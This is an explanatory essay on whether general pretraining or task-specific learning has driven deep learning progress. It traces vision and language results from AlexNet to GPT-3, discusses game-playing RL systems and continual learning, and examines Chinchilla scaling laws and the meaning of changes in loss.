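# General Pretraining at Scale or Task-Specific Learning: What the History of Deep Learning Shows

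## What exactly is being compared?

Deep learning is a way of building software in which an artificial neural network learns the rules for a task from data, instead of engineers writing them out. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually changes them until the outputs are useful. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks of this kind.

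People in the field disagree about what has made deep learning systems more capable and what will do so next. One side credits training large models on large, varied datasets and expects more of the same to keep working. The other holds that a capable system has to learn particular tasks, above all while doing them, as a new employee does. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "learning a task" can mean several procedures.

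Video editing is a useful example for distinguishing the procedures. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, when an AI system would learn that skill on the job. If a company like Patel's wanted a model to edit its interviews from transcripts and still frames, what would have to happen to the model, and when?

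### How developers make a model

The first and broadest phase is pretraining. The network processes a very large corpus of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody prepares anything for the video company at this stage. The corpus probably includes manuals for editing software, arguments about jump cuts and thousands of interview transcripts, along with recipes and case law. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the product of this phase as a compressor in a post OpenAI published in November 2026. Prediction is equivalent to compression because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a better predictor also makes a smaller file.

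Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions are on text that the developers kept out of training. For N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half every time has a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, in this case 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Many writers report L itself under the name log-perplexity. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. If his logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the number of equally likely options fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

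Those values mean little outside OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI's test data comes from its own codebase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a different dataset, or a different way of splitting text into tokens, gives a different score. No one knows how low the loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. The video company would learn almost nothing about the pacing of an interview from a model's loss on computer code. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.

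Researchers still track the loss closely because it falls in a regular pattern. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from model size, the amount of data or training computation. Data diversity is separate from the amount of data. Ten thousand hours of transcripts from one talk show are far less diverse than ten thousand hours from courtrooms, kitchens and football grounds.

Pretraining is followed by narrower training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For the video company, that dataset is a few hundred raw transcripts, each paired with a human editor's cut of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries different actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earned a reward. This requires an RL environment, which is a simulated task with a scoring rule. The company's environment might be a copy of its editing program that awards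 points when the exported file plays, runs under ninety minutes and never cuts off mid-word. A rule for whether the host would like the result is much harder to write. Amodei distinguishes the objective rewards available in mathematics and coding from more subjective ones, such as those based on human feedback.

Pretraining loss does not reflect any of this later work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stresses that the measure does not depend on the RL stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Combined test scores measure capability after all the training. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, whose values are not directly comparable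 with Epoch AI's.

The phases are less clearly separated than their names suggest. Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") reports on a panel, hosted by Patel, in which Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a "mid-training" phase where developers feed in large amounts of synthetic reasoning data. He estimated that this phase takes a model about 80% of the way to the level it reaches by the end of RL. Whether mid-training counts as general pretraining or as practice for particular tasks is partly a matter of convention, and much of the argument about recent progress depends on that classification.

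Then the developer releases the model, and the weights stop changing. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The model can still do in-context learning, which means adapting to instructions and examples in its input. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* lists an input of up to 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The video company could supply its style guide, the host's complaints and the transcripts of many past cuts. A rule that the host set in June 2026, after that cutoff, would reach Opus 5 only through its input. Software can save such notes and add them to the input next time, but the weights stay the same no matter how many videos the model works on.

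Continual learning would change that. It means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from new experience after the main training, without losing the old. Keeping the old is difficult because a network spreads what it has learned across shared weights, so an update that teaches it something new can damage the rest. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, the editing model might learn the host's dislike of long pauses and get worse at Spanish subtitles.

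Transfer and sample efficiency describe how well learning works. Transfer is how training on one task affects performance on another. Practice at coding may help a model operate editing software. Practice on advertisements may make it a worse editor if it learns to trim every thoughtful silence, which would be negative transfer. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example. If a human editor needs to hear a complaint twice and a model needs two thousand corrected cuts to make the same adjustment, the model is less sample-efficient, however good it eventually becomes.

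### Three meanings of task-specific learning

In separate training, each task gets its own model, which starts from random weights. The result is a specialist, a model for one task or domain, as opposed to a generalist, one model for many tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, could only play Go. If the video company trained a network this way on an archive of four hundred interviews, the network would have to learn English from those interviews as well as the task itself.

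Further training takes a general model and trains it, by fine-tuning or RL, on tasks that someone has chosen in advance. It can also produce a specialist, but one that builds on what the model learned in pretraining. The model stops learning when the training run ends.

Learning on the job happens after release. The system improves by editing videos and getting feedback on what was wrong with them, without anyone assembling a dataset of the host's tastes.

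Some current practice falls between further training and learning on the job. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, updates some of its models from the behaviour of its users. On Patel's panel, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it does better on an internal benchmark. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, a co-founder of the start-up Oak Lab, accepts this as an inefficient kind of continual learning. He would want to teach his own copy something specific, but the updates pool data from thousands of users or more. From Cursor's side the model learns from deployment, but a single customer gets a model trained further on other people's behaviour.

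Whether general pretraining beats task-specific learning depends on what "task-specific learning" means. If it means separate training, the claim has strong support in language, where, by Amodei's account, models began to generalise once they were trained on text from a broad scrape of the web. If it means further training, the claim makes little sense, since the leading developers pretrain their models first and then train them further. If it means learning on the job, the question remains open. Released LLMs have mostly had fixed weights, so their successes show how far a system can get without such learning, but not how much it would add.

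Both sides switch between these meanings. Patel raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. If developers had something close to a human learner, they would not need custom environments to teach it Excel or a web browser. This is an inference, perhaps a fair one, from the existence of further training to the absence of learning on the job. Amodei compared RL environments to the step from GPT‑1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction, to GPT‑2, which learned from much broader text. He said that developers want variety so that the model generalises, and do not aim to cover every skill. This is a good reply to the charge that the labs are teaching skills one at a time, but it does not settle whether the video company's model will be any better in six months.

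Javed, Sutton's co-founder and former student, says developers may pretrain as much as they want, and that the big disagreement is that they do not let the model learn afterwards. Sutton finds it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns, which a listener could mistake for a rejection of pretraining. Because neither man rejects it, a chart of falling pretraining loss, however steep, is not evidence against them.

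### The two positions

Amodei's position goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it, he argued that clever methods matter little compared with raw computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, plus some engineering to keep training numerically stable. He thinks RL follows the same pattern, with performance rising steadily as models train longer on a widening range of tasks. Broad training and in-context learning may then be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he sees a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but he claims that most of the progress toward the "country of geniuses" does not depend on it.

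Pachocki attributes more to pretraining than Amodei does. He thinks pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw them out. He admits that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has drastically raised capability without lowering perplexity. He and Amodei agree that scale matters, but they would give different explanations for a jump in performance after a long RL run.

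On the other side, Patel argues that workers build up most of their value by learning on the job, so systems that can't learn this way will change the economy much less than one would expect from their test scores. Transformer quotes him calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He still thinks AI is progressing and expects human-level systems this century.

Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that a training phase that ends is an oddity of the present field. He bases this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in, no matter how large a corpus it was trained on.

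### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first quantity to compare is total compute, and the result depends on whose compute is counted. Suppose pretraining takes P units of compute, fine-tuning for one task takes f, and training a separate model for one task takes s. For k tasks, the general route takes P + kf and the separate route takes ks, so if s is larger than f, the general route uses less compute once k exceeds P/(s − f). If P is 1,000, f is 1 and s is 11, the two routes break even at 100 tasks. The video company can leave P out of its comparison because a developer has already done the pretraining and spread its cost over millions of customers. Fine-tuning is therefore clearly cheaper for the company. A researcher who wants to know which method gets more capability from a given amount of compute has to include P.

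The amount of task data also has to match. If the company's interviews are already on the web, a general model may have been trained on them, and a specialist trained on the same archive has no real advantage in data. In comparisons with people, the model can be the one with too little data. Amodei reckons that a million words would take him days or weeks to read, while the editor in Patel's question has had six months. If a model given a week's worth of notes does worse than that editor, it may be a poor learner, or it may have had less to learn from.

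Cost of use is easy to forget because test scores don't include it. Two systems could edit equally well while one costs many times as much per video. Learning that stays in the input adds a cost with each use, because the operator must keep intermediate results for every token in scarce GPU memory, which Amodei names as the main obstacle to longer inputs. Learning that goes into the weights costs more at the start and little afterwards. Low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model, needs about as much memory per adapter as a short phone video, by Transformer's estimate.

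The last condition, whether anyone knew the task in advance, matters most for learning on the job. With that knowledge, a developer can build an environment for almost any well-defined piece of work, and further training will then look very strong. Javed's counterexample is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Human experts would have to work out what the right data is before anyone could produce synthetic training data for it, whereas a system that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them. The video company has a more ordinary version of this problem, because its host will change his mind next spring about how long an introduction should be, and a training set built today can't include that change.

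## How did general pretraining displace training one model per task?

Between 2012 and 2020, general pretraining replaced training one model per task, first in computer vision and then in language. Researchers compared the two approaches many times during this period, usually by checking whether a pretrained network could beat the best existing score on a task. The systems they tested are long obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because in several of them researchers trained the same network with and without pretraining, which would be very expensive to do with a 2026 model.

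### Computer vision, 2012 to 2020

Accounts of this shift usually start with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of hand-labelled photographs from the web, and the competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. The competition scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed image features.

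In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers had thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. AlexNet's win was strong evidence against that belief, but pretraining contributed little to it. Most of the winning entry was trained from random weights on the competition's own images. Five networks trained this way, averaged together, had an error of 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first learned to classify all of ImageNet, some 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Pretraining therefore accounts for at most about one point of an eleven-point lead, and part of that point may come from the extra layer in the pretrained networks.

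Two years later, Sharif Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) made the case for reuse in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They took OverFeat, a public network of the same type already trained on ImageNet, and left its weights unchanged. They ran photographs from other datasets through it and trained only a linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers that one of its last layers produced for each photograph. On 67 kinds of indoor scene, this got 69.0% right, compared with 64.0% for the best earlier system without a neural network, whose part detectors took weeks to select and train. On 102 kinds of flower, the figures were 86.8% and 80.7%.

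The reused features beat the best earlier systems on scenes and flowers only when cropped and rotated copies of each photograph were added to the training set. The same method won on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs of everyday objects, by 77.2 to 71.1. This result is weaker evidence of generality because ImageNet more or less contains Pascal VOC's categories.

Object detection is harder, because the system has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, and few training images came with boxes in 2013. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick and colleagues pretrained a network to classify ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned it to detect objects. They improved on the best previous result on Pascal VOC 2012 by a relative 30%, and credited both the pretraining and a new way of applying large networks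 to candidate regions of an image. On the 2007 version of the dataset, according to Sharif Razavian and colleagues, Girshick's detector scored 46.2 with the ImageNet features unchanged, which already beat earlier systems, and 53.1 after fine-tuning.

For the next few years nearly every detector began with ImageNet weights, and researchers came to believe that training one from scratch was difficult. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this belief in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. Girshick's earlier work had helped to establish the practice of starting from ImageNet weights. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random weights for five different lengths of time, using COCO, a detection dataset with about 118,000 training images and around seven objects in each. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector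 finds more of the objects and places its boxes more accurately.

| Training steps on COCO | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining gave an advantage of three and a half points with 180,000 training steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, but no advantage with three times as many.

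The network trained from random weights took three times as many steps on COCO, but the pretrained network had already gone through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs about a hundred times each. COCO images are much larger than the shrunken ones used for ImageNet, so pixels are a better measure of the work than images. On the paper's figures, the pretrained route processes roughly 9.5 trillion pixels (6.4 trillion on ImageNet and 3.0 trillion on COCO), and the route from random weights processes 9.1 trillion. If compute is proportional to pixels, then in the break-even formula P/(s − f), P (pretraining) is 6.4, s (training from scratch) is 9.1 and f (fine-tuning) is 3.0, which puts the break-even point at just over one task. Pretraining can therefore save compute from the second task onwards, even if it doesn't make any single detector better.

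Training from scratch had also looked hopeless for a technical reason. Detectors work on large images, so only a few fit in memory at a time. Batch normalisation, the standard method of keeping a network's internal values in a stable range, works badly on such small batches. A pretrained network could keep the statistics from its pretraining, but a network starting from random weights had none. Kaiming He and colleagues switched to normalisation methods that avoid the small-batch problem, which mostly removed the difficulty.

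The researchers then cut the training data. With 10,000 COCO images, the detector trained from scratch scored 25.9 and the pretrained one 26.0, even though the settings had been tuned for the pretrained detector. With 3,500 images, training from scratch scored 9.3 and pretraining 16.0. With 1,000 images, the scores were 3.5 and 9.9, and giving the from-scratch detector its own settings raised its score only to 5.4. It fitted those 1,000 images as well as the pretrained detector did but did worse on new ones. The number of images was not the only factor. On Pascal VOC, which has 15,000 training images but an average of only 2.3 objects in each, training from scratch scored 77.6 and pretraining 82.7.

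In a follow-up, *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) found that ImageNet pretraining helped a detector trained on one fifth of COCO's labels but hurt one trained on all of them. Self-training helped in both cases, with the same ImageNet photographs as extra data. In self-training, a model labels the extra photographs and a new model learns from those labels. The photographs evidently contained information useful for detection, but learning to classify them was a poor way to extract it. Detection depends on where things are, which a classifier can largely ignore. This may also be why, in earlier work that He and colleagues cite, pretraining on a dataset about 3,000 times the size of ImageNet improved results on COCO by only about 1.5 points.

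Kaiming He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining a "historical workaround" for a shortage of task data or computing power, though they expected it to last for some time. That was a fair description for object detection on COCO in 2018, but language research moved toward pretraining that same year.

### Language, 2018 to 2020

Until then, language researchers mostly trained a new network for each task. They commonly reused only the first layer, made up of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of individual words. Attempts to fine-tune a whole pretrained language model had worked poorly. A 2015 attempt needed millions of documents from the target domain to do well.

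Five systems displaced the practice of training one model per task in under two and a half years. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT in January 2018. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) introduced OpenAI's GPT‑1 that June. Google followed with BERT in October, and OpenAI published GPT‑2 in February 2019 and GPT‑3 in May 2020.

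| System | Pretraining text | Weights | Use of task data | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | 103 million words of Wikipedia | three-layer recurrent network | fine-tuning for each task | best on 6 of 6 datasets |
| GPT‑1 | over 7,000 unpublished books | 117 million | fine-tuning for each task | best on 9 of 12 datasets |
| BERT | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | 340 million | fine-tuning for each task | best on 11 tasks |
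| GPT‑2 | 8 million web pages | 1.5 billion | none | best on 7 of 8 text-prediction datasets |
| GPT‑3 | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 175 billion | a few examples in the prompt | best on a handful, behind fine-tuned models on most |

Howard and Ruder argued that the earlier failures came from bad fine-tuning technique, which overwrote what the model knew, the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. To prevent this, they trained only the last layer at first, then added the layers below it one at a time. They also gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above, so that the lower layers, which hold the most general knowledge, would change least.

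ULMFiT cut the best previous error rate by 18 to 24% on three of the six datasets and by 2 to 8% on the other three. Its data efficiency was more striking. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. As in vision, pretraining helped most where task data was scarcest. The video company, with its few hundred edited transcripts, would be in that position.

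GPT‑1 used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which handles long stretches of text better than the recurrent network in ULMFiT. After pretraining, Radford and colleagues added a single output layer for each task and rewrote the task's inputs as continuous text, so that a multiple-choice question became a document followed by the question and one candidate answer. For most tasks, three passes through the data were enough. During fine-tuning the model minimised

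L = L_task + 0.5 · L_text

where L_task is its error on the labels and L_text its error at predicting the words of the task's own examples. The second term seems to have been worth little, since the average score was 75.0 without it and 74.7 with it.

The most informative experiment in that paper removed the pretraining. The same transformer, trained from random weights on each task, averaged 59.9 instead of 74.7. Replacing the transformer with an older recurrent network but keeping the pretraining gave 69.1, so on these tasks pretraining raised the average more than the better architecture did. Without pretraining, the score fell from 82.0 to 30.9 on a similarity task with about 5,700 training examples, and from 81.8 to 75.7 on a much larger inference task. Smaller datasets did not always benefit more, however. On an inference task with 2,490 examples, pretraining added only about two points,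 and GPT‑1 scored lower than a model trained on several tasks at once.

Radford and colleagues do not report training the from-scratch transformer for longer or choosing settings specifically for it. Kaiming He and colleagues found that doing so was enough to close a gap in vision, and it might have closed some of the fifteen-point gap here. It's hard to believe it would have closed all of it, because a few thousand labelled sentence pairs contain very little English, and more passes through them would not add any.

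BERT extended the same recipe by learning to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT‑1 used only the text that came before. It raised the best score on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, from GPT‑1's 72.8 to 80.5. Users still kept a separately fine-tuned copy of BERT for every task, but by the end of 2018 models trained from random weights had disappeared from the top of the rankings.

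OpenAI then tested its next model, GPT‑2, without training it for any specific task. It had collected the model's training text from links that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The researchers posed tasks as text to continue, such as by adding "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary. Amodei, who was at OpenAI then, told Patel about giving the model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, performing a rough linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

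GPT‑2 won on seven of eight datasets, but all eight measure how well a model predicts text, which is what GPT‑2 was trained to do. On other tasks it was mostly poor. Its summaries were hardly better than sentences picked at random from the article, and its translations into French were bad. Still, it answered questions about a passage roughly as well as some systems trained on more than 100,000 examples of that task.

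Amodei attributes GPT‑2's ability to generalise, which he found lacking in GPT‑1, to its broader training text. Radford and colleagues had called GPT‑1's 7,000 books a diverse corpus and presented its nine wins as evidence of transfer. Both accounts can be true, because GPT‑1 transferred well after fine-tuning and Amodei is talking about what a model can do without fine-tuning. But GPT‑2 was also about thirteen times the size of GPT‑1, so comparing them doesn't tell us whether breadth or size made the difference.

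GPT‑3 was more than a hundred times larger again, and it could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In 2020 it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, with 32 examples per task and no change to its weights. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned model of the day scored 89.0. On one of the tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT‑3 did no better than chance. So GPT‑3 was well behind the best fine-tuned model on accuracy when prompting began to replace fine-tuning. Its advantage was that people could set it up for a new task in a few minutes, without a dataset. The best fine-tuned model had also gone through general pretraining, so neither score was evidence for training a separate model from scratch for each task.

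### Single games

In the same years, DeepMind and OpenAI succeeded with the opposite approach. They used reinforcement learning to train a system on one game until it could beat the best human players, or nearly all of them.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It had started by imitating about 30 million positions from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and self-play alone, and beat a leading program in each. In April 2019, after accumulating about 45,000 years of play, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, in both games of a match. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active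 human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

None of these skills was any use outside its game. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, and the chess network could not output a Go move because its outputs stood for chess moves. DeepMind also trained separate AlphaStar agents for each of StarCraft II's three playable factions. The training methods, however, could be reused. DeepMind used nearly the same method for all three AlphaZero games, and OpenAI used the learning algorithm and code from its Dota project to teach a robot hand to turn a block.

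The teams had set out to master single games, so their results show how far a system can go on one task when experience is unlimited and the score is exact, not that transfer failed. AlphaZero also shows that superhuman skill does not require human data, at least in a world small enough to simulate perfectly. The video company cannot simulate its viewers this way, and it could not get thousands of real ones to watch the same interview ten thousand times.

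### Two explanations for the pattern

Two people drew general lessons from all this, and others often cite them as if they had said the same thing.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) appeared a month after GPT‑2 and a month before OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have won by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Sutton observes that researchers tend to build in their own knowledge of a domain, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. But he argues that progress eventually levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scale up computation instead.

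Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by the American defence agency DARPA, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

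Sutton does not argue for pretraining in the essay. He mentions learning from "huge training sets" in speech recognition, but he never names a language model or recommends learning from human text. The Go programs he praises learned from self-play. Near the end he asks for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and text scraped from the web is largely a record of what people have discovered. Supporters of language models can reply that nobody wrote grammar rules into GPT‑3, and that Sutton was criticizing knowledge built in by hand. The text supports both readings, and Sutton's present view of language models is a separate matter.

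AlexNet fits Sutton's essay a little less neatly than he suggests. He says modern vision networks keep only convolution and a few invariances, which are assumptions such as that an object looks much the same wherever it is in a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues described those assumptions as prior knowledge that made up for data they did not have. Human knowledge had also moved from the program into ImageNet's labels, and they gave much of the credit to the people who had made those labels, calling the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

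Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" came earlier, by his account. He dates the document to 2017 but also says GPT‑1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would put it in mid-2018. The third of the seven factors he recalled in the February 2026 interview with Patel, that the data has to be broad, is the most relevant here.

Amodei calls his hypothesis basically the same as Sutton's, and both do hold that compute matters more than cleverness. But Amodei's also requires broad data, which *The Bitter Lesson* does not, and that requirement turns an argument for scale into an argument for general pretraining. AlphaZero had plenty of compute, data and training time, and a fine objective, but it lacked breadth and learned one game at a time. The document setting out Amodei's hypothesis covered that work too. He says it was not about language models in particular, and he mentions robotics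 and the RL projects of the time as part of the background.

### What the winners can prove

The method that gets the biggest budgets will usually have the best results a few years later, whether or not it was the best method to fund. This is one reason to doubt that the history is as conclusive as it looks when the winners are listed in order.

This objection is weak for the period up to 2019, because pretraining was then succeeding in language with relatively little compute. By OpenAI's own figures, training GPT‑1 took about one petaflop/s-day (a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while training OpenAI Five to play a video game took about 770. The objection is stronger after GPT‑3, which took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because we can't usefully say that GPT‑3 beat a method nobody has tried with that much compute.

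Several things changed at once between GPT‑1 and GPT‑3, and any of them could account for most of the improvement. The number of weights rose about 1,500-fold, training compute rose more than 3,000-fold, and the training text grew from roughly a billion words to 300 billion tokens and came from far more varied sources. Only small experiments changed one thing at a time, such as removing GPT‑1's pretraining or starting a COCO detector from random weights, and their results conflict on how much pretraining matters when task data is plentiful.

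Amodei says he has seen very little that is out of line with his hypothesis, but the hypothesis has seven factors, and one of them can explain almost any result that seems to contradict it. For example, pretraining on 3,000 times more images improved a detector by only 1.5 points. That could be because of the distribution of the data, or because the objective taught the network to classify objects when it needed to locate them. Either explanation may well be right, but the hypothesis predicts such a result only if someone says beforehand which factor will be lacking. To his credit, Amodei does not claim to have been certain. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave the idea about even odds.

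Past failures are a poor guide to whether a method will eventually work. By Krizhevsky and colleagues' account, many researchers in the 1980s concluded that deep networks could not be trained from random weights, but they lacked only enough data and computing power. In 2016, language researchers had good evidence that fine-tuning a pretrained model did not transfer between unrelated tasks, a problem later solved by taking smaller training steps in the lower layers. Vision researchers believed that detectors needed ImageNet pretraining until He and colleagues did without it by changing the normalisation and training for longer. Each group drew too strong a conclusion from real failures. The claim that continual learning probably won't work at scale because it never has is the same kind of argument.

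It is no longer plausible that a good vision or language system needs hand-written knowledge of its task, or that broad pretraining gives a model nothing more than a small task dataset would. Top performance doesn't always require pretraining either, since AlphaZero and the COCO detectors reached it without any. Learning after release remains an open question, because even the game-playing systems were tested with fixed weights.

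## How much capability does scale buy, and how much task data does it replace?

Model size and training data had grown together from GPT‑1 to GPT‑3. To separate their effects, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team then fitted one formula to the final losses:

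L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the team fitted to the observed losses. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token, so it measures how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow. With β at 0.28, ten times the data divides the last term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

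### What ten times the data buys

The team's test case was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the published constants and a later correction, with the loss each version predicts for Chinchilla.

| | Published fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
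| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss, 14 trillion tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants published in the original Chinchilla paper. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in that paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published constants did not fit them for two reasons. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, as the original team confirmed. The published constants imply training on about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20,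 the ratio used for Chinchilla.

On the corrected fit, ten times the data lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.043, a little over half the reduction calculated from the published constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this takes ten times as much compute. Using the same compute for about 3.2 times the weights and 3.2 times the data would lower the loss slightly further, to 1.921. Even with unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would only reach a loss of 1.899.

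The paper's main practical finding was that developers should split extra compute evenly between model size and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues write that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. That advice helps explain why developers kept building bigger models while still training them on around 300 billion tokens.

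The formula fits the data it was derived from well, but extrapolating it is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the DeepMind runs that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. Forecasters can do better with a recipe they know well. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights, and the model's actual loss was lower.

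### Why small changes in loss can matter

A fall of 0.043 in the average loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because the average covers every token and most tokens are easy. If a model improves on only one token in a hundred, raising the probability of the right answer there from 1% to about 70%, its average loss falls by 0.043. If those tokens are the results of calculations, the model has gone from almost always failing at arithmetic to usually getting it right. The same fall could also come from a tiny improvement on every token, with no new ability that anyone would notice.

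Chinchilla shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had four times as many weights and trained on much less text. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. The gain varied by subject. In conceptual physics, the score rose from Gopher's 49.4% to 67.2%, but in college mathematics it fell from 37% to 32%. Some of that variation is probably noise, since each subject has few questions, but no one could have predicted either result from the loss.

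In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models of different sizes did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks when their loss was the same. On eight of the sets, performance rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models began to do better than chance only after the loss fell to about 2.2.

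A researcher who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect the improvement. Some critics had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the exam questions using the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and still found the threshold.

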